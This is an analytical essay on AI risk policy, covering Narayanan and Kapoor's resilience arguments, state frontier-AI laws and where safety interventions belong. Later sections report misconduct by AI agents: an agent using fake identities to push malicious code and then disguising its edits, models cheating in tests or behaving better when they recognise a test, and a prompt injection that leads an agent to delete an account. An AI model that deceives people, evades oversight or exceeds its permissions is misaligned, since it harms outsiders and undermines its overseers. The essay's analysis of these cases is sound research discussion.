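In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor extended their preference for defences outside the model into a general strategy they call resilience, which means building society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, wherever it comes from. Their proposals include early-warning systems, incident reporting, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and, more controversially, the release of open models to keep power from concentrating. They reject nonproliferation, or policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers and bans on open-weight models. They expect such limits to become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. A society that relied on these limits would also be badly exposed if someone stole a model's weights.

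Narayanan and Kapoor define nonproliferation very broadly. They include removing dangerous knowledge from a model, which a company can do without a licence or treaty. Arguments against a licensing regime don't automatically apply to removing that knowledge.

The journalist Derek Thompson admires the essay but doubts its conclusions about risk. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asks what happens if AI learns to write its own code and each model builds a better one. Dangerous abilities could then develop so fast that they strain the economy, the law and government. Thompson cites Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, who puts the chance of reaching this threshold by 2028 at 60%. Past technologies would be a poor guide, because cars "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." If AI is abnormal in this way, Thompson writes, the government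 must create "extraordinary regulations" to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

This argument is about speed. It could be right even if no model can ever tell a phisher from a marketer.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied on 21 May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay also published on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't causing the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. The export controls on Fable 5, which came three weeks later, had all three to some degree.

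Narayanan and Kapoor's main practical argument is that restrictions don't gain much time. Nuclear nonproliferation has partly worked because enriched uranium is hard to get, but AI has no such bottleneck, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Holding back a closed model therefore gains a few months, unless the government also restricts open models and controls what researchers may publish. The authors compare this to the US government's earlier attempt to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and the executive branch eventually undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

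A few months may help defenders a lot or very little, depending on what they do with them. In that time, a browser maker can fix a serious flaw and send the update to its users, while a small hospital with old equipment may not even learn of the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this point. They say restricting access might help in the short run, and voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time to prepare. Their dispute with Thompson is therefore mostly about lasting controls, and they complain that he is vague about which ones he wants.

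The short gap is also a problem for resilience. If the abilities of today's best model will be widely available within months, defences have to improve just as quickly. That requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of schools, utilities and small businesses to act on warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the federal government "isn't exactly well known for being competent" at such work, and that its efforts so far have been underwhelming. They say it should get better at ordinary policymaking, which is good advice but protects nobody in the meantime. They ask supporters of controls to say where the controls would stop, and they should also say what to do if the government doesn't improve.

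The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep advanced models from bad actors may worsen this neglect by diverting money and political attention from better cyber infrastructure, and may also concentrate power in a few companies and agencies. Concentrated power seems a more serious danger than diverted money, since telling a company to delay a model costs a government very little.

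### The same premise, the opposite policy

*Frontier AI Regulation* starts from much the same premise about context and recommends requiring developers to assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, and monitor it for problems afterwards. The paper also discusses licences.

Which policy is better depends on whether a later defence can catch the harm and whether anyone can undo it if it gets through, so the premise alone doesn't settle the question. A bank can sometimes recover a stolen payment, but nobody can recall a released pathogen or the downloaded weights of an open model.

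In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell build similar considerations into a test. They accept that restricting an ability may reduce legitimate use more than misuse, but argue that a restriction is justified if other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and a targeted intervention is available. Many of their options are safeguards around the model rather than changes to it, such as limiting who can use it, filtering its outputs and making outputs traceable to a user.

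One of Anderljung and Hazell's cases is spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to a particular person. Refusing to write emails would fail their test because it isn't targeted at misuse. Account monitoring, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favour, does better, so the two approaches can lead to nearly the same policy on phishing. They differ more over pathogens, where the potential harm is far greater. This strengthens the case for restrictions under Anderljung and Hazell's test, but Narayanan and Kapoor would still rely mainly on screening DNA orders and controlling materials.

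### What state laws require

American states have begun to regulate developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as The Paypers (2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act*. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, and is the first state to require independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

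| Duty | State | What the duty attaches to |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | California, New York | The developer and its frontier models |
| Report critical safety incidents | California (within 15 days), New York (within 72 hours) | The developer, once an incident happens |
| Protect whistleblowers | California | The developer, as an employer |
| Undergo an annual independent audit | Illinois, from 2028 | The developer |

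None of these duties applies to a particular use of AI, such as sending bulk email, or to companies that only host someone else's model, though Narayanan and Kapoor wanted monitoring rules for such companies. Other laws cover uses. Ordinary fraud laws apply to phishing, whatever tools the phisher uses. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act is a downstream defence against one of the harms for which Narayanan and Kapoor found a substantial marginal risk.

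The state laws are still closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's position than they appear in the table. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they wrote that regulators should generally focus on the use of AI rather than its development, but they made an exception for transparency and supported incident reporting and whistleblower protection. California's law also includes a version of marginal risk, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information from a model if much the same information is publicly available from another source.

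SB 53 also defines a frontier model by the 10²⁶ compute threshold that Narayanan and Kapoor called arbitrary. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it, so a company may be able to release a leading model without publishing the report that California requires for each new frontier model. This is a serious flaw in the law and supports their complaint about compute thresholds.

The Illinois audits come closest to Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation that outsiders lead red teaming. But an auditor who checks whether a company followed its own safety framework may never find out what a skilled hacker could do with the model.

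Narayanan and Kapoor's views have moved in a direction that favours duties on developers. They now say they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. During testing, the developer chooses the task, the tools and the level of internet access, so a law that regulates only customers' use of AI would miss those risks.

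## Where the model itself matters

In May 2024, two months after the essay appeared, Cullen O'Keefe replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had made a number of important points "and some incorrect ones". He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model. He writes that choosing between the model, the system and the deployment context takes skill, and that blanket statements excluding any of them are unhelpful.

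Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this, since they had already said that training models to refuse some requests is important. The two sides are also partly answering different questions, so O'Keefe can be right about where to intervene even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about what determines the harm. Changing a model can be the cheapest way to reduce a harm that depends on context, just as a speed limiter in a car prevents some crashes that also depend on the road. The remaining question is how many serious risks call for changing the model.

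### Outputs that are harmful whoever asks

Sexual images of children are the clearer of the two exceptions that Narayanan and Kapoor allow. No purpose would make a request for them acceptable, so a model can refuse without information about why the user is asking. Refusing also turns away almost no honest users. The model can still make errors, for example over an adult who looks young, but these concern the picture, which it can examine, rather than the user's intention.

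Their other exception, memorised copyrighted text, is less clear-cut. A tester can look for this defect in the model alone by giving it the opening of a novel and checking whether it continues word for word. But whether the output wrongs anyone depends partly on context. A novelist may be trying to recover a lost chapter of their own book, and short quotations are often lawful.

Some readers thought the list of exceptions was too short. A commenter on AI Snake Oil added toxicity, slander, hate speech and bias, and argued that developers can treat such problems in the model, especially if they train it for a specific use. This is a good point about specialised models. If a bank trains a model only to answer questions about accounts, the bank already knows the context, and the model can refuse to write marketing emails with almost no loss of usefulness. The phishing argument applies most strongly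 to general-purpose models, which also have to be useful to marketers.

### Blocking a whole subject

A developer can also refuse an entire category of request, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept for nude images in their corrected footnote. Whether this is worthwhile depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the share of requests that come from people who intend harm, *u* the amount by which a refusal lowers such a person's chance of success, *H* the harm if they succeed, and *C* the cost of refusing an honest user. Refusing everyone is worthwhile if

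*p* × *u* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

For phishing emails, *u* is close to zero, because a phisher can write them unaided. For intimate images, *u* is larger, since many people who would make them lack the skill, and *C* is fairly small. In advanced virology, *H* could be enormous, but *C* is also substantial, because the honest users include people developing vaccines.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in a million requests about advanced virology comes from a would-be attacker, that a successful attack would cost $1 trillion, and that each refusal costs an honest researcher $20. If refusing lowers the attacker's chance of success by one in 100,000, a million refusals prevent $10 million of expected harm and cost researchers about $20 million. If it lowers the chance by one in 10,000, they prevent $100 million of expected harm at the same cost. The case for blocking therefore depends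 on how much AI helps non-experts.

Developers test for this before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes how Anthropic checked whether its models could help people with little expertise through the main steps of making a biological weapon. The tests included long virology tasks developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio.

Two studies with human volunteers support different conclusions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. Because the comparison group could search online, this result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that models add little to what is already available there.

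In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt tasks in a real laboratory that resembled the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those given language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those given only the internet. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's other argument, that the hard part is the lab work. But only about four people in the first group and five in the second succeeded, too few to rule out a useful effect. In the cell-culture task, 69% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The models also date from mid-2025, and those on sale at the end of 2026 are much more capable. The trial gives reason to doubt that AI had made pathogens easy to produce in 2025,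 but it is a poor basis for setting *u* to zero now.

*Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) argues for some blanket prohibitions. It describes alignment as sensitive to context, so an answer that suits a classroom may be wrong elsewhere. Attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control would instead set limits that hold in every context, such as never giving detailed instructions for making a human pathogen more lethal. These limits avoid the missing-information problem because they don't depend on who is asking.

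They propose applying such limits in three places. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, alter the trained weights, or put filters and permission checks around the finished model. Retraining often only suppresses an ability, so further training can bring it back. Leaving material out of the data is more promising for open-weight models, whose users can remove any filter and undo later training. Siddiqui and colleagues concede that even this may fail, because a capable model can sometimes work out the missing knowledge from harmless facts.

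They also concede that virology serves both vaccine developers and attackers, so a hard limit still has to fall somewhere within the subject. The inequality supports a narrow limit, because few honest people need step-by-step help making a pathogen more lethal, while a great many need to know how viruses replicate. A narrow limit won't stop everyone, but as Siddiqui and colleagues reply to the objection that removal is futile, making an attack harder still stops attackers with limited resources.

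### Harm nobody asked for

In all these cases a person wants the harmful result. Another reader asked about a model that does something malicious without being asked. The reader wrote that a user would like to know that the model won't turn on them, "and this seems a model property." A third reader said the essay conflates the claim that model properties are not enough to ensure safety with the claim that they "cannot pose a safety issue". The phishing argument supports only the first claim. A flaw in the model could still be dangerous in almost any deployment.

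In 2024 such behaviour was mostly hypothetical. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, saw it during a test of hacking ability. AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

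The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the model behind Fable 5. The agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, researched its maintainers and created fake identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

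The setting contributed a good deal. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' security classifiers. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. Without internet access, the same model could not have reached the maintainer.

But the setting doesn't explain everything. AISI reports that the agent sometimes behaved this way even when it had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. These figures suggest that the models differ, but the evidence is weaker because the runs weren't independent. One agent left messages and accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and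 later agents found and used them.

The follow-up experiments are better evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, but gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026), in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

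This result differs from the phishing case, in which the model lacks a fact that would change the right answer. Mythos 5 attacked just as often after it received the relevant fact, so more context would not have fixed the problem. Preventing the attacks required either different training or a safeguard outside the model.

### Comparing models in the same tests

To separate the model's contribution from the setting's, one can keep the tasks and permissions fixed and change only the model. AISI did this in a study of cheating, which it defines as reaching a goal through actions that the rules ban or that lie outside the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The differences among OpenAI's three models could be chance, but the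 difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 probably isn't. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI concluded that training techniques, "including alignment training", shape cheating substantially.

The security startup Gray Swan found a far wider range in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which covers 25 scenarios. The first column of figures below gives its results. The other two apply those results to 1,000 similar tasks, assuming that permission checks block 95% of attempts to cheat (an invented figure).

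| Model | Runs with cheating | Attempts in 1,000 tasks | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8 | 0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 41 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80 | 4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 509 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 628 | 31 |

Every model faced the same scenarios, so the scenarios can't explain the nearly eightyfold difference. The developer alone can't explain it either, since Google made both Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These scores would be useful to someone choosing an agent to work unsupervised, even before they knew exactly what the job was.

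The scores don't measure how much damage the cheating would do. An agent that fakes a test result in a hobby coding project does less harm than one that cheats while managing a hospital's records. The permission checks in the example cut successful attempts by a factor of twenty for every model, but they might work less well against a capable model that looks for ways around them. A buyer would want both tight permissions and a model that rarely cheats.

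A low score can also mislead if a model behaves better because it recognises the test. Newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5 in AISI's replays, but more often remarked that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. Asking the model doesn't settle such questions, since models in AISI's cheating study described their own attempts to cheat as wrong less than half the time. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation. That seems right, since Mythos 5 also reasoned that real people were simulated.

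A model can also receive false information about its setting. Anthropic investigated four other incidents in which it had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. Those incidents are weaker evidence about the model than AISI's replays, because the testers had given it the wrong context.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's reply on misalignment

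In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor discuss misalignment, in which a model pursues ends that its developers and users did not intend. They accept that a model might appear aligned during testing and behave harmfully later, but they regard deception as an engineering problem to be worked on during development and after release. They argue that better AI also helps to detect deception, and that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect a model's internals. Many defences against a misaligned model, like those against misuse, would be downstream.

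The July incident supports the last point, because the defence that worked was a maintainer reading the code before accepting it. But AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A volunteer who maintains software in the evenings can refuse one suspicious submission, but perhaps not hundreds a week.

Calling deception an engineering problem also concedes much of what O'Keefe wanted, because developers would do a large part of that engineering on the model, by retraining it and studying its internals. The reply therefore makes a case for optimism about misalignment, but gives little support to the idea that safety work should mostly happen outside the model.

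Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations won't trust an AI system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. This is sensible advice, but it looks doubtful as a prediction after 2026, when a government institute with strong safety practices gave Mythos 5 open internet access and, by its own account, had not revisited the risk quickly enough as models improved. A record of good behaviour is also weaker evidence of reliability if the model can tell which tasks are tests.

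### Permissions that the model can't see

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) extends the essay's reasoning to agents. Li and Zhao argue that developers can train a model to avoid harmful text because the harm is in the output, but that whether an action such as deleting a record is harmful depends on what the user authorised. In their view, the model doesn't see what the user authorised, so no amount of training can teach it to stay within those limits.

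They describe an agent that retrieves a document containing a hidden request to demonstrate an account-deletion feature by removing a particular user. The original model refuses, but a version trained to resist such attacks deletes the account because the request contains none of the suspicious wording it learned to look for. The trained version gives in to 78% of attacks of this kind. They also cite evidence that ordinary agents use more authority than they need. Tools with narrow access are harder to use than those with broad access because the agent has to specify more, such as a folder or an account.

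They propose checking permissions outside the model. The agent proposes an action, and a separate program compares it with what the user has permitted, then allows it, narrows it or asks a human. In AISI's test, such a program could have let the agents download tools but stopped them from creating GitHub accounts. AISI has since begun building finer network controls of this sort.

This is good engineering advice, but the claim that safety "cannot be installed in weights" is too strong. The phishing argument works because the phisher knows the missing fact and has a reason to hide it. An honest user has every reason to tell an agent what it may do, and can usually do so in the instructions. Whether the agent then respects those limits depends largely on training. In Li and Zhao's own example, the original model refused where the retrained one complied, so retraining clearly made the agent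 act less safely.

Li and Zhao's account of text is also hard to reconcile with the essay. They write that disinformation is equally harmful no matter who asked for it or what system surrounds it. But the phishing email in Narayanan and Kapoor's example is also text, and it harms nobody until someone attaches a malicious file. A better test of where the model itself matters is whether it has, or could have, the facts it needs to decide.

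### Testing a part and testing the whole

Safety engineers use the term "safety element out of context" for a part they assess before knowing where it will be used. McDermid and colleagues find such a part difficult to assess even when it is an electric motor. A carmaker might fit one motor to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, and the engineer has to analyse every arrangement. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses, so McDermid and colleagues think engineers can judge the benefit or risk of an ability such as autonomy only in a particular application.

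Narayanan and Kapoor still want developers to test models. Engineers "downstream" should be able to learn from this "upstream" work how a model tends to go wrong, and then ask what each failure would do in a given product. For example, models often do badly on data unlike their training data, so an engineer working on a self-driving car could ask whether a system trained in France would misread German road signs. The cheating rates could be used in the same way. A hospital that knows an agent cheats in 4% of test runs can ask which records the agent could falsify, and restrict its access to those.

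McDermid and colleagues also warn against common mode failures, in which two protections fail in the same way at the same time. If a company trains an AI agent and the model supervising it on the same data, the supervisor may miss exactly the mistakes the agent makes. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from several companies, so buying the supervisor from a different developer may not be enough. A simple program that blocks outgoing connections doesn't share those weaknesses.
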